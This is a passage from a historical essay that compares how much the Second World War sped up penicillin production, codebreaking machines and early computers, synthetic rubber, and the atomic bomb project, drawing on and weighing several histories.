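CMR backed chemical synthesis as well, because natural penicillin was impure and expensive. As late as April 1944, a pound of pure penicillin cost about $45,000 to make. Chemists on both sides of the Atlantic also expected synthesis to be manageable.

Chemists struggled to synthesize penicillin because they did not know its structure. In late 1943 Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham proposed that the molecule contained an unusual four-membered ring, but Merck's chemists could not confirm this. The British and American molds also produced two different penicillins. X-ray crystallography confirmed the ring in early 1945. By December there was still no practical process for synthesis, and the US government withdrew its support. John Sheehan of MIT achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957.

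OSRD's contracts for synthesis were worth only about $0.4 million, but total spending was higher because several leading firms paid for their own work. More money probably would not have produced a usable supply during the war, since synthesis took another twelve years after the structure was known. Swann nevertheless credits the research with preparing the way for the partly synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

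The malaria program, with contracts worth $4.8 million, also looked for new molecules. Chemical companies were wary of revealing their compounds, so the program let them submit information in confidence. More than 100 firms and institutions contributed to its survey. The program's new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war, as did synthetic penicillin.

### Which step had been waiting for money

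A lack of money and a customer had held back large-scale fermentation, while synthesis required new knowledge. Better strains and growth media were an intermediate case, because finding them required discoveries, but researchers made those discoveries by searching widely with familiar methods, which more staff could speed up.

Germany is useful evidence here because it had much of the knowledge needed to make penicillin but did not commit to producing it. Bernhauer, by then an active member of the SS, developed his own deep-fermentation process for penicillin in Prague. But the German authorities favored the sulfa drugs their own chemists had invented, and gave penicillin little priority until it was too late. Injectable penicillin became available in Germany only in October 1944, in very small amounts.

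Gluconic acid gives a rough idea of the peacetime pace. A German factory opened in 1936, nine years after Bernhauer published his process. Penicillin reached mass production three years after Florey arrived in America. If that stage would otherwise have taken nine years, the war made it three times faster and brought mass production forward from about 1950 to 1944. Measured from Fleming's discovery in 1928, development was only about 1.4 times faster.

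The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Penicillin was far more valuable than an industrial cleaner, so companies might have hurried even in peacetime. But they also had good reasons to wait, because they could not patent the molecule and feared that synthesis would make their tanks worthless.

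## Codebreaking and the first electronic computers, 1932 to 1948

Unlike penicillin, which civilian patients needed, codebreaking machines were useful to hardly anyone outside government. *Mechanising the Information War* quotes an observation from an official British history of 1945 that peacetime offers little reason to invent equipment for which there is no general demand. During the war, Britain and the United States built hundreds of codebreaking machines. One British design, Colossus, contained well over a thousand vacuum tubes, and people often cite it as evidence that the war created the computer.

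### Too many settings to try

Most of the German forces used a cipher machine called Enigma. Each key press sent a current through three wired wheels, which replaced the typed letter with another. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. A plugboard also swapped pairs of letters.

To read a message, a codebreaker had to know how the operator had set all these parts. The operator could choose and order three wheels from a set of five in 60 ways. The wheels had 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, starting positions, and there were roughly 150 million million ways to connect the plugboard. Multiplying these numbers gives the 158 million million million settings that *The Polish Connection* cites. A machine testing a billion settings a second would take about 5,000 years to try them all.

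Almost all of that number comes from the plugboard. The wheels have only about a million settings, which a machine can search. Codebreakers therefore looked for tests that could find the wheel settings without trying every plugboard arrangement.

### From the Polish bomba to the Bombe

Codebreakers had to find out how Enigma's wheels were wired before they could search the settings. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2006) puts the theoretical number of possibilities at 3 × 10^114, counting every possible wiring. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the actual wiring in late 1932, with help from key settings that a French spy supplied. He and two colleagues read German messages for much of the next seven years.

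The Polish bomba, a 1938 machine, exploited a German procedure. An operator chose a three-letter setting for each message and sent it in cipher twice, so the first and fourth letters of the six-letter group stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. *Resurrecting Bomba Kryptologiczna* gives an example in which three messages contain the groups WAVWHA, IWABWN and OTWYZW. In each group, W appears twice, three places apart. Few wheel positions can produce all three repeats, provided that the plugboard leaves W unchanged. The bomba ran three pairs of Enigma wheel sets through every position to find those that did.

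A Warsaw company built six bombas in November 1938, one for each order of the three wheels then in use. The next month the Germans began choosing the three wheels from a set of five, so the same method would have needed 60 machines. Poland shared its results with Britain and France in 1939.

Alan Turing's Bombe, which he designed that year, did not need the doubled setting. It tested a guess at part of the message, such as a standard phrase from a weather report. At each wheel position, the machine started from an assumed plugboard connection between two letters and traced what it implied for the other letters. A contradiction, such as one letter plugged to two others, meant the assumption was wrong. Codebreakers could rule out a position if every assumption failed there. In 1940 Gordon Welchman added a circuit that exposed many more contradictions by using the fact that plugs work both ways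 (if A becomes B, then B becomes A).

According to Haigh and Priestley's *Contextualizing Colossus* (2020), the first prototype bombe, a machine for breaking Enigma, reached Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, in May 1940. Turing reportedly boasted that ten bombes would keep Enigma broken, but a maker of punched-card equipment eventually built about 200. In early 1942 the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Enigma machines, which multiplied the work by about fifty. From mid-1943 the American company NCR delivered 121 high-speed bombes of its own.

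### Tutte's statistical test

The German high command protected its most important messages with a different machine, made by the Lorenz company. It was attached to a teleprinter, which represents each character as five bits (L is 01001). Twelve wheels generated another stream of bits, the key, which the machine added to the message. Two equal bits gave 0 and two different bits gave 1, so adding the same key again restored the original. In January 1942 William Tutte, a young mathematician at Bletchley who had never seen the machine, deduced its structure from intercepted messages.

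Codebreakers still had to find where the wheels started for each message. Five of the wheels, the chi wheels, moved after every character and had 22 million combinations of starting positions. In November 1942 Tutte found a way to test two chi wheels at a time. These had 41 and 31 positions, which left only 1,271 combinations (41 × 31) to try.

*Colossus: Its Origins and Originators* (Copeland, 2004) describes the method, which works on changes between neighboring characters. The codebreaker adds the first two bits of each character in the intercepted message, then writes 1 where this sum differs from the previous one and 0 where it doesn't. The codebreaker does the same with the output of the two chi wheels, from a trial starting position, to produce a second stream, and then counts how often the two streams agree.

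They agree about half the time at a wrong starting position and slightly more often at the right one, because of a flaw in the machine. Five other wheels, the psi wheels, either all moved or all stood still, and they contributed no changes while still. German text, with its repeated characters, also contributed more 0s than 1s. Adding 0 changes nothing, so the pattern of the chi wheels remained partly visible.

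If the streams agree 55% of the time at the right position, that position scores about 2,750 in a message of 5,000 characters. Wrong positions score about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 35, so the right one is easy to pick out. In a message of 1,000 characters, the right position scores about 550 and wrong ones about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so about one of the 1,270 wrong positions will score as high by chance. This fits Copeland's remark that the method needed a message of about 1,000 characters or more.

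The test required only counting, but trying 1,271 positions on 5,000 characters took 6.4 million comparisons. A person making one comparison a second would have needed more than ten weeks without a break.

### Why Flowers wanted valves

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had taught Turing, proposed doing the counting electronically. The first machine, Heath Robinson, compared two loops of paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the output of the wheels. It succeeded on a test message in June 1943, within two days of its delivery to Bletchley. But the tapes were hard to keep in step at high speed, and staff had to punch new ones whenever the wheel patterns changed.

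In February 1943 Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office research station at Dollis Hill in London, suggested generating the wheel patterns with vacuum tubes. That would leave only the message tape, which could run much faster on smooth pulleys.

Colossus would need more than a thousand valves, and many engineers thought that number could never all work at once. Coombs (1983), in *Making of Colossus*, remembers a colleague saying of valves, "Nasty things. They break." Flowers (1983), in *The Design of Colossus*, writes that his experience showed otherwise. The Post Office had thousands of valves in its network, and they rarely failed as long as nobody moved them or switched them off. According to Copeland, Flowers had already used 3,000 to 4,000 valves in an experimental telephone installation in 1934. Colossus therefore depended most on a skill developed in peacetime telephone work.

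Flowers later said that Bletchley showed no interest in Colossus until it saw the machine working, and Copeland accepts this. Haigh and Priestley found letters from the time that suggest otherwise. In March 1943 Newman wrote that the idea was basically right, and that he was glad Dollis Hill would pursue both machines, with the simpler one as insurance. Churchill's chief military adviser had already authorized whatever staff and materials the work needed. Haigh and Priestley think Flowers confused Colossus with a bitter argument over the Enigma bombes, in which Bletchley did reject his valves. Letters from 1943 are better evidence than memories from decades later. But Haigh and Priestley also found no mention of Colossus in Bletchley's papers between April and October 1943, so Bletchley's support may have been fairly passive.

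### Building Colossus

Flowers gives the construction time of the first Colossus as 11 months. Haigh and Priestley say the detailed design and construction took about four months, starting around September 1943, because the engineers had already developed the tape reader, logic circuits and counters for the Robinsons. The machine first ran at Dollis Hill in December. It reached Bletchley on 18 January 1944 and completed its first job on 5 February, but it needed constant repairs for weeks and approached full operation only at the end of March.

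| Machine | In use from | Valves | Characters per second | Time to try 1,271 positions on 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Robinson | June 1943 | Few | 2,000 | 53 minutes |
| First Colossus | February 1944 | About 1,600 | 5,000 | 21 minutes |
| Second Colossus | June 1944 | About 2,400 | 25,000 (effective) | 4 minutes |

The times in the last column are calculated from the speeds and leave out preparation. In practice Colossus had a larger advantage than these times show. In March 1944 it handled about 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson, partly because nobody had to prepare wheel tapes for it. Colossus helped to find the chi settings but did not decrypt messages itself. Another group then worked out the remaining wheels by hand.

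The tape limited the speed of the first model. When Flowers and his colleagues ran it at 9,700 characters a second, the tape broke and flew off in pieces at nearly 60 miles an hour. The improved version kept the tape at 5,000 characters a second but tested five wheel positions during each pass.

Work on this version began before the first machine was finished. Bletchley had overlapped these stages with the Robinsons too, ordering 24 of them a month before the prototype was assembled. At the end of February 1944 it asked for twelve Colossi by 1 June. Flowers said this was impossible but promised one. An engineer fixed that machine's last fault in the early hours of 1 June, five days before the Normandy landings. Ten Colossi were running when Germany surrendered.

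### Similar projects that failed

The same war also drove several American codebreaking projects that failed or accomplished little. Vannevar Bush's attempts to combine electronics with microfilm, before and early in the war, repeatedly failed. The US Army began a machine called Freak in mid-1942 and gave up two years later because its counters and memory never worked reliably. The Navy's Amber was meant to test 335,000 characters a second but managed 800, and it arrived after the Allied victory. Bell Telephone Laboratories built a million-dollar bombe that worked but accomplished little, because Britain would not share its Enigma methods while Bell was designing it.

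Haigh and Priestley attribute the success of Colossus to the Post Office's long experience in building equipment that ran unattended, and to its close contact with the codebreakers. This seems right. The failed projects also had urgency and government money, so those cannot explain why Colossus succeeded where they did not.

### ENIAC and the stored program

In 1943 the US Army contracted with the University of Pennsylvania for an electronic machine to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim at different ranges. People with the job title "computer" had been doing this work by hand. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed the machine, ENIAC, with about 18,000 valves. Unlike Colossus, it could do general arithmetic, but it was not finished until late 1945, after Japan had surrendered. Its later uses included weather prediction and calculations for atomic energy.

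Users had to change cables and switches by hand to set up a new problem on ENIAC. Before ENIAC was complete, its designers were planning a successor, EDVAC, that would keep its instructions in the same electronic memory as its numbers. Users of such a stored-program computer could change the problem by loading new instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann described the design in a 1945 report, though Randell (1980), in *The Colossus*, notes that people still argue over who deserves the credit. By March 1946 Turing had produced a more detailed design that drew on von Neumann's report.

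On 21 June 1948, a small prototype at the University of Manchester became the first stored-program machine to run. Newman had set up the laboratory there after leaving Bletchley and had learned about the EDVAC plans in America. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn, who built the prototype in about 18 months, came from Britain's wartime radar laboratory.

### Did the war create the computer?

Randell argues that the Colossus project was an important reason Britain worked so energetically on computers after 1945. Flowers wrote that it showed Newman and Turing what electronics could do and started them thinking about computers. In America, the Army paid for ENIAC, an 18,000-valve calculator that probably no civilian customer would have ordered in 1943.

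But the main ideas were older than the war. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine, which could carry out any computation by following instructions on its tape. The physicist C. E. Wynn-Williams had built electronic counters by about 1930. John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, began an electronic machine for solving systems of equations in 1939, two years before the United States entered the war. In Berlin, Konrad Zuse started building mechanical computers in the 1930s and finished a programmable machine made of telephone relays in 1941.

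The war also interrupted some of this work. Atanasoff left for naval research before his machine was reliable, and the machine stayed in a basement during the war. Bombing destroyed Zuse's relay machine in 1943. At MIT, Bush had proposed a program-controlled electronic computer in 1937 and 1938, and NCR was paying for research on its circuits. Randell reports that the MIT group broke up in 1942 because the military needed its staff. Flowers had to postpone his plans for an electronic telephone exchange, and his group completed the basic design only around 1950.

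Historians also disagree about whether Colossus was a computer. Randell described it as a special-purpose, program-controlled one. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, reply that it did no arithmetic beyond counting and that its users could not change its basic sequence of operations. They had declassified documents that Randell lacked, and their description of what it could do is more convincing. But Colossus could still have influenced computing by showing that thousands of valves would work together reliably.

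### What secrecy cost

Few people were allowed to learn this lesson from Colossus. When Flowers and a colleague visited ENIAC in the autumn of 1945, they could not mention their own machine. Britain released nothing about Colossus until 1975. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) describes the first release as a single page and a few pictures.

In a later book, Copeland suggested that the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier if the Colossi had gone to a public research center. That estimate seems far too high. Newman himself thought the machines too specialized for other work and wanted to reuse their counters, and the United States turned down the offer of one. The Army made ENIAC public in early 1946, which showed that a machine with thousands of valves was possible. Secrecy therefore delayed that lesson by about two years, and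 Newman and Turing still took what they knew into British computing. Flowers and his team probably lost more, since for thirty years they could not claim credit for the machine or cite it as experience.

### How much of the speedup survives

It makes no sense to calculate a speedup for Colossus, because nobody would have wanted such a machine without a war. The pre-war projects suggest that somebody would have built a stored-program computer within a few years of 1948 even without the war. If that had happened between 1950 and 1955, the war saved two to seven years. The speedup is only a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 if measured from Turing's 1936 paper, and about 1.4 to 2.4 if measured from the ENIAC contract of 1943.

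These dates are guesses. The earlier one assumes that the MIT group would have stayed together and that companies such as NCR would have kept funding its work. The later one assumes that the companies would have lost interest once they saw what thousands of valves cost.

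## Synthetic rubber after the loss of Asian supplies, 1939 to 1955

The Japanese offensive that cut off the United States' quinine in early 1942 also cut off most of its rubber. By April the country had lost about 97% of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). Most rubber went into tires, but a tank also took about a ton and a battleship 75 tons. Americans had used 781,000 long tons in 1941 (a long ton is 2,240 pounds). Stocks peaked at 634,000 tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at the 1941 rate.

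### Three remedies before the war

In 1930 an Army major named Dwight Eisenhower warned that a war in the Pacific would quickly leave the United States short of rubber. The government could have bought a large stockpile, grown rubber at home or built a synthetic rubber industry, but it had done little of any of these by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

Stockpiling was the simplest option. It depended largely on Jesse Jones, a Texas businessman who controlled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's main lending agency. Jones doubted that Japan would cut off the supply and hoped for lower prices. When a warehouse fire destroyed 15,000 tons in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the government had insured the rubber. He later argued that if he had bid more, growers would have held back their rubber, hoping for a still higher price. Field replies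 that the growers had plenty of spare capacity, and that Jones could have threatened them with competition from synthetic rubber.

Field calculates that it would have cost about $780 million to buy and store an extra 1.34 million tons of natural rubber, enough to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war. Building the synthetic plants and running them for two years cost about $2.2 billion. Field assumes a price of 20 cents a pound, which is probably too low, because that much rubber was more than a year's world output before the war. But even at 40 cents, the stockpile would have cost only about $1.4 billion.

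Eisenhower had recommended guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, and proposed subsidizing 400,000 acres of it in the United States, enough for about 71,000 tons of rubber a year. Wild guayule from Mexico had supplied 19% of the rubber in American goods in 1910, before revolution disrupted the business. Rubber prices collapsed in the Depression, and Eisenhower's proposal was forgotten. Congress paid for planting in March 1942, but guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers plowed most of it under before it yielded much rubber.

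Synthetic rubber had powerful backers, but it was expensive. According to American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, in August 1940 an advisory committee proposed plants to make 100,000 tons a year, at a cost of about $100 million. Jones cut the plan to 40,000 tons. In early 1941 he cut it again, to four pilot plants of 2,500 tons each, after his deputy estimated that existing supplies would last about three years. War production officials got the 40,000 tons restored that May. Within months of Pearl Harbor, the target rose to 800,000 tons.

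### What the Germans already knew

Natural rubber consists of long chains of isoprene, a molecule with five carbon atoms. Nobody could yet make isoprene cheaply in bulk, so chemists instead used butadiene, a gas with four carbon atoms. The general-purpose American rubber, GR-S (for "government rubber-styrene"), combined three parts butadiene with one part styrene, a liquid that chemical companies already sold.

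Workers mixed the two in soapy water, which kept them in tiny droplets while the molecules linked into chains. An additive limited the length of the chains, because longer ones would have made the rubber too tough to shape. The reaction produced a milky latex, much like rubber tree sap, and workers then curdled and dried it.

The German chemical company IG Farben had developed this rubber, which it called Buna S, by 1929. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, explains how the recipe reached America. Standard Oil of New Jersey had shared research and patents with IG Farben since the 1920s, and in September 1939 it acquired full American rights to their joint patents. By then the Nazi government had been paying for synthetic rubber plants for several years in its drive for self-sufficiency. German use of synthetic rubber rose from 5,000 tons in 1938 to 40,500 in 1940.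 The Soviet Union had been making a related rubber from alcohol for even longer. GR-S was therefore clearly within reach before the United States lost its Asian rubber supply.

### The fight over butadiene

Butadiene was the bottleneck. It had no other commercial use, so there was no existing production to divert. Oil companies proposed to make it by stripping hydrogen from gases found in natural gas and refineries:

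butane (C₄H₁₀) → butylene (C₄H₈) → butadiene (C₄H₆)

The alternative was to join two molecules of alcohol, removing water and hydrogen:

2 C₂H₅OH → C₄H₆ + 2 H₂O + H₂

Making rubber from petroleum was expected to be cheaper. Even in 1945, butadiene cost 10.5 cents a pound from petroleum and 41 cents from alcohol. But the petroleum plants were complicated, their processes were new, and the butylene they used was also an ingredient of high-octane aviation fuel. The alcohol plants were simpler and used fewer scarce materials.

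Planners initially chose petroleum, partly because of cost and partly because explosives factories also needed alcohol. Most industrial alcohol was made from Cuban molasses, which German submarines could intercept. Farm-state politicians answered that the country had surplus grain and whiskey distilleries that could process it, and they suspected the oil companies of steering the program toward their own products. Field agrees that Standard Oil's commercial interests shaped the program's design. Both explanations are plausible, because petroleum was the better choice for a lasting industry, but the country needed rubber as soon as possible.

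By the spring of 1942 the program also included large alcohol plants. Congress was not satisfied and voted in July for a separate program based entirely on grain alcohol. President Roosevelt vetoed the bill on 6 August and appointed a committee to investigate.

### The Baruch committee

The financier Bernard Baruch chaired the committee. Its other members were James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, and Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT. They reported in five weeks. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, compared the rubber the country had with what it needed until January 1944:

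| | Long tons |
|---|---|
| Natural rubber in stock, 1 July 1942 | 578,000 |
| Expected imports | 53,000 |
| Military and other essential needs | 842,000 |
| Shortfall | 211,000 |

The needs in this table include no rubber for tires on the country's 27 million passenger cars. The committee therefore called for nationwide gasoline rationing and a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit. The country had plenty of gasoline overall, but driving less and more slowly would save tires.

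On the technical dispute, the committee advised, "Bull the present program through." It judged that every process in the program would eventually work and refused to replace any with a newer one, but it recommended extra capacity, including more butadiene from converted refineries and more alcohol. Solo objects that the committee never asked whether the last few hundred thousand tons were worth the steel and labor they would take from other war production.

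The committee harshly criticized the program's management. Several agencies had overlapping authority, and the government relied on one part-time technical adviser. Officials had not taken up a Soviet offer to share information, although the Soviet Union had been making synthetic rubber for more than ten years. Roosevelt accepted the recommendation to put one person in charge and appointed William Jeffers, the president of the Union Pacific Railroad.

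### Government plants, company operators

The RFC paid for nearly all of the 51 plants and leased them to companies for a dollar a year each. It also covered the operating costs and paid the companies a fee. In December 1941 the Attorney General had exempted the rubber companies from antitrust law so that they could pool their patents. Industry and government agreed on a common recipe for the rubber on 26 March 1942, according to *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a short history from Technical Reports and Standards at the Library of Congress.

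Standardization had its own risks. To save scarce materials, officials ordered that new polymerization plants, which combined the butadiene and styrene, all follow a single design, a compromise between the designs of four companies. Conant and colleagues pointed out that nobody had ever run such a plant, and asked for one to be built quickly to reveal any problems early.

Output grew very fast once the plants were running, but stocks of natural rubber kept falling.

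| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Natural rubber in stock at year's end (long tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 230 | about 530,000 |
| 1942 | 3,721 | about 443,000 |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 139,594 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 93,650 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 45,000 |

The output figures for 1942 to 1945 come from the Polymer Science Learning Center, and the 1941 figure from American Affairs. The stock figures come from Field, American Affairs and, for 1942, a wartime Time article.

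The committee had called for 450,000 tons of GR-S in 1943, which it considered the critical year, but the plants made about 40% of that. The main problem was with the plants that made butadiene from petroleum, which competed with the aviation fuel program for equipment, labor and butylene. The three largest did not start production until 1944. Attempts to save time by using second-hand refinery equipment also went badly, and engineers had to replace much of it.

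The alcohol plants supplied over 80% of the butadiene in 1943 and about 65% in 1944, at times running at more than twice their rated capacity. Planners had first passed over the alcohol process, but it rescued the program, which in effect had two parallel approaches to its hardest problem.

### Triumph or narrow escape?

American Affairs calls the synthetic rubber program a triumph of industrial policy. The United States built a major industry in about three years, at a third of the cost of the atomic bomb project. That figure covers only construction, and with two years of operating costs included, Field puts the total at about the same as the bomb project's.

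Field considers the program late and badly designed. That it was late is hard to dispute, and American Affairs largely accepts this. In the spring of 1941 Frank Howard of Standard Oil estimated that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months. Output caught up with demand in the second quarter of 1944, 28 to 30 months after Pearl Harbor, so the crash program went about as fast as Howard had predicted. If the government had started in August 1940, when it first had a plan for 100,000 tons, output would have caught up by early 1943 on the same schedule.

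Field argues that the government should have concentrated from the start on making butadiene from alcohol. Making all of the petroleum butadiene of 1944 from alcohol would have cost about $120 million more at 1945 prices, a bearable sum, although heavier demand might have raised the price of alcohol. Solo reaches a similar conclusion and estimates that 163,000 tons of additional alcohol-based capacity could have replaced 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity. The petroleum plants gave the country a cheaper source of butadiene after the war, but that benefit came too late to help in 1943.

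Field also disputes that synthetic rubber ended the shortage. GR-S was less sticky than natural rubber and heated up more when it flexed, so manufacturers had to blend the two for most products. Airplane tires needed natural rubber. Blends also took up to a third more labor to process, and from January to August 1944 the factories could not keep up. Unused synthetic rubber piled up while the natural stock shrank. Field counts this disruption among the causes of a wider fall in wartime manufacturing productivity.

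He writes that the country would have run out of natural rubber in 1944 if a joint US–British board had not redirected supplies from Ceylon. The shortage at the end of that year was a little less severe than the stock of 93,650 tons makes it seem. Natural rubber made up only 13.2% of the rubber used in 1945, according to a government report that Solo quotes. At that share, the stock would cover about a year of consumption at the 1944 rate, even without imports. But factories needed some of it as working stock, and the War Production Board expected supplies to run out in 1946 if the United States invaded Japan.

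Field's claim that a shortage of rubber made an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible is weaker. American rubber consumption rose by 222,000 tons between 1943 and 1944, and he assumes that the invasion would have required all of that increase. Some of it probably had other causes, and he acknowledges that landing craft were also short.

### How much time the program saved

In 1943 Time reported that experts had compressed ten years of normal development into two, a fivefold speedup. This was a guess, made before most of the petroleum plants were working. If normal development would have taken ten years, counting from Pearl Harbor to the spring of 1944 gives a speedup of about four.

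It may be roughly right. Without the war, tire companies would have had little reason to switch, since natural rubber averaged about 10 cents a pound in peacetime and GR-S sold for 36 cents in 1943. They might have waited until synthetic rubber was better or cheaper, which happened around 1950. But those improvements might also have come later without a wartime industry to build on.

### What the shared research produced

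The companies and universities in the program exchanged about 8,000 technical reports between 1942 and 1953. By mid-1952 the government had spent $40.9 million on the research, including about $24.4 million for companies and $12.9 million for universities. The patent agreements had allowed production to start without long negotiations, but Solo found that they were much less successful at producing new technology.

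He blames the incentives. A company that ran a government plant received the same fee whether or not it improved the process, and had to share what it discovered. As the wartime agreements ended between 1946 and 1952, the government replaced them with research contracts on similar terms. Committees made up largely of the recipients decided how to spend the money.

The government credited its program with two major advances, but Solo traced both to companies that had no research contracts at the time. The first was cold rubber, a tougher GR-S made at lower temperatures. Goodrich had patented a process for making it before the war, but wartime officials rejected it because refrigeration equipment was scarce. After the war, Goodrich had a government contract and no commercial reason to pursue the idea. Phillips Petroleum found the method in reports on German research and developed it. Tires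 with cold rubber treads lasted an estimated 10% to 30% longer than those with natural rubber treads.

The second advance was to add cheap oil to an especially tough form of GR-S, which cut material costs by perhaps 20%. Emmett Pfau, a young chemist at Goodrich, had the idea, but his managers were not interested. He took it to General Tire, which developed it with a Canadian company and introduced it in 1951.

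Solo's most striking example is a rubber made from isoprene that closely matched natural rubber. Finding a full substitute had been the main goal of the government's research. Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced such a rubber about six months after the government sold its plants, and Solo suspects that they had kept their best work outside the program. The timing fits his suspicion but doesn't prove it, because new catalysts that the German chemist Karl Ziegler discovered in 1953 had also made these rubbers easier to produce.

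His case histories are persuasive about incentives, but they probably understate the program's contribution. Phillips relied on German findings that the government had collected and circulated, and the RFC paid for later development and testing of cold rubber. University research may also have had benefits that would not appear in a list of commercial products.

### Selling the plants

The government tried to sell its plants soon after the war but found few buyers for the main ones. The Korean War delayed a later plan, and Congress authorized a sale in 1953. In January 1955 a commission recommended selling plants able to make 689,600 tons of GR-S a year. It reported that the prices came to about 99% of the plants' replacement cost after depreciation.

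Solo doubted that the public had got full value, because there was little competition. All but one of the GR-S plants received only one bid, from the company or companies already running the plant. Outsiders lacked the operators' experience and had reason to fear that the operators were holding back unpublished research.

Canada had avoided some of these problems by turning its wartime plant into Polymer Corporation, a state-owned company that had to earn its own profits. Polymer worked with General Tire on oil-extended rubber. It also solved the problem of inner tubes cracking in the cold, after Standard Oil had shown little interest.

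## The atomic bomb, 1938 to 1945

The atomic bomb was a much bigger gamble than synthetic rubber. German factories had already been making the same rubber for years when the United States began building its plants. The government chose its production methods for the bomb in November 1942, before anyone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction or made more than tiny samples of the material a bomb would need. Less than three years later, it had two kinds of bomb.

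### Fission and the chain reaction

Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project* that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called hopes of harnessing the atom "moonshine". Physicists could then split atoms only by firing charged particles at them, and about one particle in a million hit a nucleus. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified in 1932, have no charge and enter a nucleus much more easily.

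In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. Frisch named the process fission.

Each fission also releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If two of them do so every time, the number of fissions doubles with each generation, and after 80 doublings it is about equal to the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. According to *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one.

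A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface or end up in nuclei that do not split. A large lump has less surface for its volume than a small one, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material in which each fission causes, on average, one more.

In natural uranium, only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. A bomb also needs a reaction driven by fast neutrons, because a slower reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split.

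### From tons to kilograms

In 1939 most physicists who considered the question thought a bomb would need tons of uranium. Nobody had that much, so there seemed to be no danger, as Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* explains. Enrico Fermi, who was studying chain reactions at Columbia University, also thought a bomb unlikely.

Nobody had calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235. Around February 1940 Frisch, by then at the University of Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls what would happen with a large sample of it. They worked in Oliphant's department, where the first cavity magnetron ran that month. *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) describes how they put rough numbers into a formula that Peierls had published the previous autumn and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

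The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was nearly 80 times too low. They had overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits, but the rest of their analysis was fundamentally sound, according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). The mistake probably helped start the British project, because producing 46 kilograms of an isotope that nobody had yet separated in quantity would have looked far less practical in 1940.

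Frisch and Peierls worried that German scientists might have had the same idea. Their memorandum reached Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air defence, who had a committee of physicists look into it. This group, the MAUD Committee (1941), reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make an effective bomb, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. It estimated that a plant to make enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, or roughly $20 million.

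The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does not explode. Britain would have to pay for most of the factory before finding out whether the bomb worked.

### The American decision

The American effort had begun in October 1939, when President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, drafted with Szilard's help, about the danger of a German bomb. The government first funded the work in February 1940, with $6,000. Experiments that spring did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible, according to the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

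Vannevar Bush, whose OSRD supervised the early research, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium could matter in the war. Its first two reports, in May and July 1941, disappointed him. In the first, the Academy gave no date for a bomb except that it would certainly not come before 1945, and in the second it promised no immediate uses for uranium. A draft of Britain's MAUD report arrived a few days after the second, with a specific plan from physicists Bush respected. He took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further approval.

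A third Academy report, in November, was much more positive. It estimated that an all-out effort could produce bombs in three or four years for roughly $80 million to $130 million (Reed, 2020, *Piles of piles*). The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later, within the forecast time. The cost estimate was far too low, as the project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945.

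Fear of a German bomb had therefore started the project before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The attack removed most of the remaining limits on its funding. In March 1942 Roosevelt wrote to Bush that time was "very much of the essence".

### Four routes to bomb material

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so no chemical process can separate them. Their masses differ by only about 1%, and any method that relies on this difference needs either enormous machines or many repetitions.

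Electromagnetic separation sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so collectors can catch the lighter and heavier atoms separately. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram of uranium-235. Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, greatly improved the output by using the huge magnets of his particle accelerators. A review committee still doubted in late 1942 that he could produce enough for a weapon. James Conant, Bush's deputy, disagreed because this was the one method that might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. They compromised on the size of the plant.

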